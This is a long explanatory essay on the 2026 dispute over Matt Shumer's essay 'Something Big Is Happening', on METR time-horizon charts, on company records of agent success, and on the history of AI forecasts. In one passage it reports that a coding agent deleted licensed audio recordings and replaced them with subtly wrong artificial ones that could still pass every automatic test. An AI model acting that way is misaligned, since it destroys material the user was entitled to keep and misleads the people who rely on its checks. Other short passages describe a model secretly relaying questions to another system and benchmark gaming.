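These surveys cover the tools, but hardly cover how companies and enthusiasts promote them. A developer can work with an agent all day and still be exasperated by the next announcement. Kumar, for example, uses AI every day and considers it powerful, but writes in *Something Big Is Being Sold* that the most widely shared AI essay of 2026 felt more like a pitch than an analysis.

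Someone who used to enjoy programming might resent AI more as it improves, and more honest advertising would not change that. In the State of Devs survey, 46 percent of those who answered disagreed that AI had been good for their state of mind, and JetBrains found that 46 percent felt less ownership of their code. Neither complaint implies that the code is bad.

Programmers who mock an essay about AI might doubt the technology, or they might believe in it and think the author is making it look ridiculous. Both reactions often appear in the same forum thread, and an outsider can easily mistake one for the other. The essay that bothered Kumar provoked both reactions.

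### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, the company behind the AI writing assistant HyperWrite. In the second week of February 2026 he published a nearly 5,000-word essay, "Something Big Is Happening". *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the shorter version that Fortune ran, begins by asking readers to recall February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd. About three weeks later, he writes, the entire world had changed. Shumer thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger.

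This opening makes it awkward to disagree. Readers who find the essay overblown have just been told that people felt the same way shortly before the pandemic, so their doubt looks like a sign that Shumer is right.

The Indian Express' *‘This is much bigger than Covid’* quotes a fuller version of the next passage, in which Shumer says he is writing for his family and friends, who keep asking about AI and getting a polite "cocktail-party version". He says the honest version would make him sound mad. At the end he presents forwarding the essay as a kindness by asking readers to share it with someone they care about.

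Most of his evidence is personal. He says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and returns to find it finished, with no corrections needed and better than he would have made it. In that time the AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks the buttons and makes its own revisions. When he tests the result, "it's usually perfect". He insists that people in technology are only reporting what has already happened to them, not making predictions. That is true of his account of his own work, but in the rest of the essay he predicts the same for lawyers, doctors, accountants and nearly everyone else who works at a screen.

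He also answers objections in advance, writing that anyone who still thinks AI has stopped improving either hasn't used the current models, has a reason to play them down, or is going by what they remember from 2024. His list omits critics who use the latest models every day and still disagree with him.

Shumer then advises readers to pay $20 a month for a good model, try it on their real work for an hour a day, save money and reconsider what they tell their children about careers. He says there is a "brief window" in which the first person in the office to do this will be the most valuable person in the room. He adds that readers can follow him on X to find out which model is best.

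The full essay, which ITmedia's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026) summarises in Japanese, has more evidence than Fortune's version. Shumer cites METR's time-horizon trend and OpenAI's statement that its new GPT-5.3 Codex had helped debug its own training. Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February, had convinced him that he was no longer needed for his technical work.

### Who read it and who praised it

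The essay had 40 million views and 18,000 reposts on X within about a day, according to Mediafax's *Scrisoarea virală a unui CEO care compară inteligența artificială cu COVID-19*. That is about one repost for every 2,200 views. ITmedia reports more than 80 million views by 13 February. X counts a view when a post appears in front of someone, even if they scroll past it. In om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik guarantees that very few people read the whole essay, which took him a dozen attempts.

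Many of those who praised the essay were investors or technology writers. Mediafax reports that Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, agreed with it completely, and that David Haber of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz admired its advice on getting ahead in a large company. TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time* ranked it among the most important essays of the AI age so far. Siegler, in *Love It If We Made It*, thought it a pretty good overview for ordinary readers, mainly because it was easy to digest. Fortune's editor-in-chief was enthusiastic, but the next day Jeremy Kahn, also at Fortune, called it fear-mongering built on faulty assumptions.

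Programmers were less impressed, and several of their rebuttals circulated on Hacker News. Some of the fiercest critics took rapid AI progress seriously. In *AI Fraudster Matt Shumer Wrote "Something Big is Happening"*, published on LowEndBox, a site about cheap web hosting, the writer had taken notice of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's long 2024 essay about an intelligence explosion, but found no facts or data in Shumer's essay. The writer was therefore willing to consider a more extreme forecast from someone who argued for it at length. The headline's accusation of fraud is the writer's opinion.

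Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, objected for a different reason. They want many more people to use AI, and they agreed that it can do complex work at record speed, but they thought Shumer's tone would frighten people and encourage legislators to restrict it. They also saw a contradiction in Shumer's complaint that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future, since he then explains that anyone can now build an app by describing it.

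### The missing data

The best-known rebuttal came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he called the essay "weaponized hype". He objected that Shumer gave no data to show that AI could write whole complex apps without mistakes, and that he cited METR's task lengths without mentioning that the tasks were about coding or that the AI only had to succeed half the time. Marcus added that Shumer had left out METR's 2025 trial, in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

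Marcus also quotes Kelsey Piper, a journalist often optimistic about AI, who found Claude Code sometimes perfect and sometimes maddening. Once it deleted recordings of English sounds that Piper had permission to use and replaced them with artificial ones that were all subtly wrong. An app using the replacements could pass every automatic test and still teach children to mispronounce words.

Marcus's criticism is strongest on what Shumer left out and weaker where it sets its own standard. Marcus says no AI can reliably do, without error, every five-hour task that humans can do, but no human can either. The METR trial also used tools about a year older than those Shumer described. Marcus concedes that something had changed in recent months. A friend of his, a skilled programmer, said Shumer's account matched his own experience, except that the AI got the right answer only "sometimes". The friend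 thought this made the AI more dangerous, because people stop checking a system that nearly always looks right.

Shumer could have answered much of this by publishing one of the apps, its code and a full record of the session. Other programmers could then have counted the bugs and seen how much he helped the AI. A commenter under Marcus's post complained that people like Shumer never say what the AI actually did. Developers who told Stack Overflow that they trust AI when they can verify its work would probably want to verify the claims in an essay about AI too.

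Shumer's past made readers more suspicious. In September 2024 he released an AI model, Reflection 70B, and called it the world's top open-source model. VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral* recounts that independent testers couldn't reproduce the results, and that some found evidence that the model was passing questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised and said he "got ahead of himself", but didn't fully explain what had happened.

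Shumer had already made one impressive claim about AI that others couldn't confirm, which is a good reason to doubt his unsupported statement that AI's work is usually perfect. It is no reason to doubt METR's measurements, which he only quoted. Critics sometimes jumped to conclusions too. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, has no doubt that Shumer used AI to write it. Another of Marcus's friends assumed he hadn't, and mockingly asked why not if AI was so good.

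A few days later Shumer said the reaction had been much more extreme than he expected. Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI* quotes him as saying that people had a right to know "even if there's a small chance" of events going as he expected. He also said the world might become very weird, but added "or we may not!" This position is far easier to defend than the one in his essay, where he wrote that he *knew* the next two to five years would be disorienting. If the essay had been this tentative, fewer people would have objected to it, and probably far fewer would have shared it.

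### How much is AI like February 2020?

The comparison between AI and the coronavirus is partly right. A quantity that keeps doubling looks unimportant for a long time, and the people closest to it notice first. Cowen's "base-raters" underestimated the coronavirus for this reason.

An outbreak that doubles every three days grows 128-fold in three weeks. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, the same growth takes just over four years. Even if it doubles every four months, as some of the data suggested at the time, it takes more than two years. Four years is fast for a society, but it leaves time to hold elections, pass laws and reconsider decisions more than once. And 128-fold growth in task length would not mean 128 times the effect on anyone's job.

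Pavón's main objection is that a virus spreads whether or not institutions allow it, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules. This is the slow-diffusion argument again, and it works well against the suggestion that everything could change in three weeks. The pandemic also shows that institutions can move quickly, since offices and schools around the world closed within weeks, but they were responding to an emergency they couldn't ignore. An accountancy firm that puts off buying software faces no similar pressure unless its competitors start taking its clients.

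Pavón also remarks that Covid didn't need a 5,000-word essay to convince people it was real. That was true by April 2020, but in February many people still needed convincing, and those who wrote such essays were right to do so. The need for persuasion therefore doesn't count against Shumer, but it doesn't support him either, because warnings about things that never happen also need persuasion.

Evidence about the virus also accumulated within weeks, as countries with very different governments counted the same disease and the same deaths. A shift in office work is much harder to count, and people disagree about whether a given layoff has anything to do with AI. Malik prefers a friend's version of the comparison. During the pandemic, ordinary people watched science happen in real time, with its reversals and rival experts, and many drew conclusions before the evidence was in. Malik thinks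 people are doing the same with AI. This comparison can't be used to predict how fast AI will change things, but it fairly describes that week on X.

### What happened afterwards

Ten months later, Shumer's essay looks better on AI's progress than on its reliability.

| Claim in February 2026 | Verdict in December | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI has not hit a wall | Right | In a METR test, people worked much faster with Claude Fable 5 than with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February |
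| AI has begun helping to build better AI | Right | METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI |
| Agents can do most of a programmer's technical work | Right for many | Over half of employed developers with coding agents used them for more than 60 percent of their tasks in a month, as IT之家 reports |
| The finished work needs no corrections | Wrong for many | 42 percent of developers spend more time correcting or rewriting AI's work |
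| Whatever half works now will be nearly perfect in six months | Too strong | 38 percent have trouble getting the results they want |
| Most people at most companies are ignoring AI | Out of date for programmers | 96 percent of employed developers use it at work |
| Half of entry-level office jobs could go within one to five years | Too early to say | Amodei made this forecast in May 2025, so it runs to 2030 |

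His claim about progress was already well supported when he wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models' scores on a test of fixing real software bugs rose from the low single digits to nearly the maximum in two years. It also reports that scores on a test of reproducing published research results rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

Shumer's account of leaving an agent alone for hours would also surprise fewer programmers now. Libnanews reports that Uber attributes more than 70 percent of its change requests to agents. But some of those changes are tiny, so the figure doesn't mean that agents do 70 percent of the work. Uber's engineers also still approve changes and make decisions along the way, which Shumer said he had stopped doing.

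His most dramatic claim is hard to test. He wrote that the capability for massive disruption could exist by the end of 2026, and that the effects would take some time to spread through the economy. Even if jobs don't disappear, the capability might still exist. A forecast of how many lawyers or accountants would lose their jobs by a certain date would have been much riskier and much more useful.

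The practical advice to spend an hour a day with a good model still holds up quite well, since it is a small commitment and might help whichever side is right, but how people spend the hour matters. Libnanews describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior engineers used a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 percent in a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations understood more than those who handed over the whole task, but participants chose their own approach, so other differences between them could explain this. Shumer recommends using AI as a tutor and also leaving it to work alone for four hours, and people who mostly do the second may not learn very much.

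### What a seller's interest proves

The quickest objection to the essay was that Shumer sells AI. VibeCodeHQ quotes Tim Rice of the Daily Wire, who summed up the essay as a man who sells AI tools warning that AI is coming for every job and that the only way out is to pay for tools like his.

Testimony is less informative when the speaker has a stake in the outcome, because they might have said the same thing anyway. Suppose a programmer with nothing to sell has a 60 percent chance of writing an essay that calls the tools transformative if they are, and a 10 percent chance if they aren't. A reader who initially gave the claim a 20 percent chance should raise that to 60 percent after reading the essay. If the writer were a seller with a 90 percent chance of writing it if the claim were true and a 60 percent chance if it weren't, the reader should go up to only 27 percent. These numbers are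 invented, but they illustrate how a seller's essay can still be evidence, though much weaker evidence.

Evidence that others can check doesn't lose value because a seller cites it. METR's figures are the same whether Shumer quotes them or Marcus does. A seller can still mislead by choosing which figures to quote. Kumar checked the essay claim by claim and found almost nothing false, but thought Shumer had removed context that would have made the facts less alarming. A seller's interest is therefore a good reason to look for what is missing, as Marcus did with the 50 percent success rate, rather than to stop reading.

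Shumer's interests are also more mixed than Rice suggests. He invests in AI, so he gains from attention and from enthusiasm for the field. But if, as he says, anyone can describe an app and have a working version within an hour, then anyone can copy HyperWrite, and it isn't obvious that his company would do well in the world he predicts.

The critics have interests too. Malik points out that everyone in the argument is selling a book, a newsletter, a reputation or an audience, and Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting language models. Chilson and Frazier are affiliated with the Abundance Institute, which works on AI policy, and their reply ends by calling for laws, including one that would limit governments' power to restrict the use of AI.

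The surveys also come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Sonar, which sells code review, found that developers don't review enough code, and JetBrains, which sells programming tools, found that AI tools are widespread. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* that developers' scepticism is now a "critical safeguard" and that they need to know where an answer came from. This conclusion suits a company that built its business on answers from people, but it may well be true. Stack Overflow helps others to judge by publishing each respondent's answers anonymously, and Our World in Data has used them to calculate its own figures.

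## Whether capability charts describe real work

Shumer and Marcus both argued from METR's time-horizon chart, as do most people in this dispute. The chart shows that the length of tasks AI can do has grown exponentially since 2019. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. Most critics accept that the chart measures something, but they doubt that its tasks closely resemble anyone's job.

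### How METR makes the chart

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark, nearly all of them in software and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take days. METR times skilled professionals on many of these tasks and pays them extra for speed or success, according to the programming blog emptysqua.re. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Each AI model then tries each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

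For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 percent horizon, the shorter task length at which the model should succeed four times in five.

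Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of about 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours. Those figures make *b* equal to 1, so the curve puts Mythos's chance of success at 94 percent on a one-hour task, 67 percent on an eight-hour task and 33 percent on a 32-hour task.

One of the chart's main authors says in a list of its limitations (METR, 2026) that people often misread a time horizon as how long an AI can work alone. When models solve a task, they usually do it much faster than a person would.

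In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and estimated the horizons again.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 to 3 hours 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 | 1 hour 57 to 8 hours |
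| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 | 2 hours 50 to 12 hours 9 |

These intervals are too wide to show reliably which of two neighbouring models is ahead. The January revision as a whole raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. The long-term trend is much more certain, because the horizons in the table differ by a factor of about 90, and an error of a factor of two at either end would leave most of that growth intact.

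### What the trend implies

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR colleagues, who introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January revision gave the same figure for the whole period but shorter doubling times for recent years, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

METR updated the chart again on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

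Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 16 hours, two years of doubling every seven months gives 16 × 2^(24/7), or about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Doubling every four months gives 16 × 2^6, or about 1,000 hours, six months' work. Forecasts become even more sensitive to assumptions if the doubling time itself keeps shrinking. The METR author notes that one such assumption in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

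It is also unclear what a horizon of six months would mean. All of METR's original tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work with others. An AI with a six-month horizon might be able to replace an employee who reports to a manager every week, or it might complete a whole six-month project without guidance. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a human, so results on them can't show which is true.

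### Is a 50 percent success rate useful?

Mythos's score of 16 hours on a graph of the length of tasks AI can complete set off a panic on X in May 2026. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the graph does not measure reliability, because it requires only 50 percent success, and that it covers only software. He added that the tasks take a day or two, while engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

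Reliability matters because small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). At 99 percent per step, it will complete ten steps about 90 percent of the time, but a hundred steps only about 37 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic helps explain why horizons can grow so quickly. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If it makes half as many errors, it has an even chance of completing 138. Every halving of the error rate therefore doubles the horizon, so fairly modest improvements in accuracy can produce dramatic growth on METR's chart. (Real agents also notice and correct some of their mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.)

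One of Marcus's readers answered that 50 percent success can be transformative when someone checks the work, but disastrous when the work goes straight to a customer. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours, the AI succeeds half the time, and checking its work takes two hours. Trying the AI first then takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 10 hours of human time, saving six. If checking takes eight hours, trying the AI first saves nothing. The value of a 50 percent success rate therefore depends mainly on how hard the work is to check, which is the problem Lin and other sceptical engineers describe.

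The METR author largely agrees with Marcus. A 50 percent horizon of a given length doesn't mean that people can hand all shorter tasks to a model, and some work isn't worth automating below 98 percent reliability. But the 95 or 99 percent figures that Marcus wants would be very hard to produce. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would be zero.

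Marcus also acknowledges that the 80 percent chart has roughly the same shape as the 50 percent one. For Mythos, the two horizons are two doublings apart, or about eight months at a four-month pace. On METR's tasks, then, a stricter standard delays each milestone by less than a year. The gap shows that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean 16 hours of dependable work, but it is only weak evidence against the trend.

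### Tasks that a computer can mark

The objection that METR tests only software is harder to answer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer by looking at the screen. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but in visual computer use they were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes in visual computer use. The METR author also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

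Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of how they differ. A computer marks every task, which leaves little room for judgement. None of the tasks requires working with or competing against anyone else, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. This affects the individual horizons more than the trend. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical engineers, every horizon on the chart would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if METR misjudged long tasks by a different factor from short ones. It may have, because in January it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had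 estimated the times for the rest. The METR author says a colleague worries that such errors could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

AI companies may also train their models on tasks similar to METR's. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original chart depended on just 14 tasks in the important range of a few hours. Most of the tasks that could be among them were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI had publicly said it was targeting. METR has since added tasks, but companies can still train on similar ones, because anything a computer can mark can also serve as training material. To avoid overstating the models' abilities, METR would have to write more realistic exercises than the companies do.

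The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 fell within this easier range, so it probably took less improvement than the chart suggests. This can't explain the growth since then, which happened above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises steadily with length.

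In some sets of real jobs, how long a job takes seems unrelated to how hard it is for a model. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, and found that a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. The METR author says he still doesn't know why.

METR's November update begins to address the missing judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where Hong works.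 None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, even though two of the six lead its own capabilities index. This shows that models with the top benchmark scores can still produce work an employer wouldn't accept. It is little evidence about the rate of progress, because a model could improve a great deal and still fall short of that standard.

### OpenAI's and Google's records of real use

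In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them, sorted by how long each task would take a person. Google later published a similar chart. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses this data to argue that the well-known capability charts badly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

Naam calculates that the 80 percent horizon, the length of task on which agents succeed 80 percent of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark scores imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, or about nine hours and six hours. Naam derives these longer figures from a rule of thumb that five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the horizon, rather than directly from METR's tests. Naam says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor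 of more than 100.

Part of the gap arises because METR and OpenAI measure task length differently. METR's testers are skilled but often new to the particular problem, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as 160 minutes for METR might therefore count as 16 at OpenAI. If the full tenfold difference applied, the gap would shrink to three- or fourfold, or about two doublings.

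An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to the share of tasks that are impossible. Suppose 15 percent of real requests are too vague or broken for anyone to complete. An agent would then have to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. On the Mythos curve, that would cut the 80 percent horizon from four hours to one, but the 50 percent horizon only from 16 hours to about 11. If 20 percent of requests were impossible, even a perfect model would have an 80 percent horizon of zero. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, impossible ones and faulty tools, but the result depends heavily on how common these problems are.

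Naam's claim about growth matters more than the size of the gap. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, even a 100-fold gap would mean a delay of a little over two years. But Naam finds that from June to October, OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend.

OpenAI's headline figures suggest how this can be true while agents improve quickly. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these four figures, with the tasks treated as three and six hours long, gives a 50 percent horizon that rises from just under an hour to about 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling every five months. But the 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, doubling every year and a half.

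This calculation is rough, and the 80 percent figures assume that the curve still holds for tasks much shorter than two hours. If it does, OpenAI's agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail short ones nearly as often as before. METR's chart would then be a reasonable guide to how fast agents are improving at work that somebody checks, but it would be a poor way to predict when that checking will become unnecessary.

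OpenAI's benchmark results don't show this. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the company's version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At that rate, by Naam's rule of thumb, the 80 percent horizon would double about every 3.7 months.

The company records have their own weaknesses. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures exaggerate progress if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents bungle, and understate it if they now delegate harder ones. The mix of tasks matters because success varies widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour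 research tasks* gives rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. OpenAI's September report, its first on the subject, also relied on an AI system to judge whether tasks had succeeded. It found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth. But in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. METR found a doubling at Anthropic, so either the companies or their methods differ. Google's account became less clear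 when its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported.

Naam's work has already become a standard reply to people extrapolating from capability trends. The commentator Richard Hanania, who thinks AI is a normal technology and prefers to judge it by market indicators, used one of Naam's charts to answer a critic who had cited METR's trend. Naam's evidence supports a narrower conclusion, since it covers two companies and only a few months of growth at one of them.

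### When will the curve flatten?

Marcus also argues that nothing keeps doubling forever. He calls the opposite belief the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. An eight-pound baby that doubled its weight in its first four months and kept up that pace would weigh more than a trillion pounds before its 13th birthday. Marcus says AI might run short of chips or energy, or the methods that work in programming and mathematics might fail on problems whose answers nobody can formally check.

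In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually flattens, but argues that knowing this doesn't help anyone predict when. A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted, wrongly, that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's data and forecast a slowdown, but the next model's result was well above their forecast.

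Alexander thinks the best way to predict a turning point is to understand what drives the trend. For trends that nobody understands, he suggests Lindy's law, which says to expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, it had lasted seven years when he wrote, and the rule becomes:

chance of lasting at least *t* more years = 7 / (7 + *t*)

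This gives an even chance that the trend will last another seven years and a 22 percent chance that it will end within two.

What Lindy's law predicts depends on which trend one chooses. The faster doubling began only around 2024. If it is two and a half years old, the law gives a 44 percent chance that it will end within two years, though it might end by speeding up, as the older trend seems to have done. Lindy's law is a decent argument against confident claims that AI is about to stall, but it gives little support to a forecast that needs the fastest recent pace to continue.

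Alexander challenges sceptics to explain what will cause the slowdown. One forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, offers an explanation, although its author expects human-level AI fairly soon. It attributes the faster pace to a rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Once this makes up a large share of a company's computing budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget. The post therefore predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of the slowdown by November.

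### What would settle it

People on both sides want more data. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously, asking for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence." Naam wants Anthropic and other companies to publish the kind of records OpenAI publishes.

A good test would use several hundred tasks drawn at random from what employees at several companies had done the month before, so that nobody could select tasks that suited AI. Specialists who knew the work would supply the human times. Reviewers would judge each result without knowing who or what had produced it, and check some months later whether it had caused trouble. The researchers would also record all the time people spent writing prompts, waiting, and checking and fixing the output. The METR author says that turning a time horizon into an estimate of how much AI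 speeds up research requires this kind of data, for example from screen recordings.

Every new model would need to attempt the same tasks, which AI companies must not see in advance. Using the same tasks would prevent changes in what people delegate from looking like progress. It would also avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second productivity trial, because researchers could compare an old model with a new one instead of asking people to work without AI.

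Asking people what they prefer is much easier than measuring their output. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Their answers show that they value the new model, but not how much more work they finish with it.

The test would need about 200 tasks for each model to reliably tell an 80 percent success rate from a 90 percent one, and more if the researchers wanted separate results for short and long tasks. A year would probably be enough for a clear answer. If the 80 percent horizon doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year, and Naam would be wrong about the trend. If it grew by only about half, as the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures suggests, companies would still need people to check most of what AI produced, even if METR's chart kept rising steeply.

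## Whose predictions have come true

Computer scientists learned to distrust forecasts about AI because the founders of their field repeatedly promised far too much. In the past few years, most forecasters have instead underestimated what AI would be able to do. Their record on predicting how AI would affect society is more mixed.

### The early promises

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a lecture written with his colleague Allen Newell. They forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Chess took forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The theorem took nearly as long: in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from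 the 1930s. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years, which they still can't. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* also lists Marvin Minsky's forecast, in 1970, of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. (Minsky maintained that the magazine had misquoted him.)

Simon was right that computers would win at chess and prove new theorems, but it took about four times as long as he expected. Early programs solved small problems by trying many possibilities, but that success was a poor guide to larger problems, which have vastly more possibilities to try. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead means considering 35², or 1,225, sequences, and looking ten moves ahead means 35^10, or nearly 3 quadrillion.

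The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for RAND, and later in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that rule-following programs would not lead to general intelligence. He thought people rely on intuition and bodily skill that nobody can write down as rules. He was largely right about those programs, which never acquired common sense. He was less reliable on particulars. He had emphasised how badly computers played chess, but he lost a game to one in 1967. Much of his argument also doesn't apply to modern AI, which learns from examples instead of relying on people to write the rules.

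In 1973 the British government's research council published a survey by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had had the major impact its researchers promised. The government then stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, Congress had told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a clear military use, and in 1974 the department's research agency cancelled a large project on speech recognition. Funding returned in the 1980s for *expert systems*, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists, but the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987. Anyone who worked through both of these slumps, which researchers call AI winters, had good reason to be wary of later promises of human-level machines.

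Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, made the best-known bad forecast of the following era. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His advice to stop training radiologists would have been bad even if his forecast about AI's capability had come true on time, since radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and are responsible for the diagnosis.

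### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on world events. The institute wanted to know whether participants could change each other's minds and how accurate their forecasts were. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

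| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
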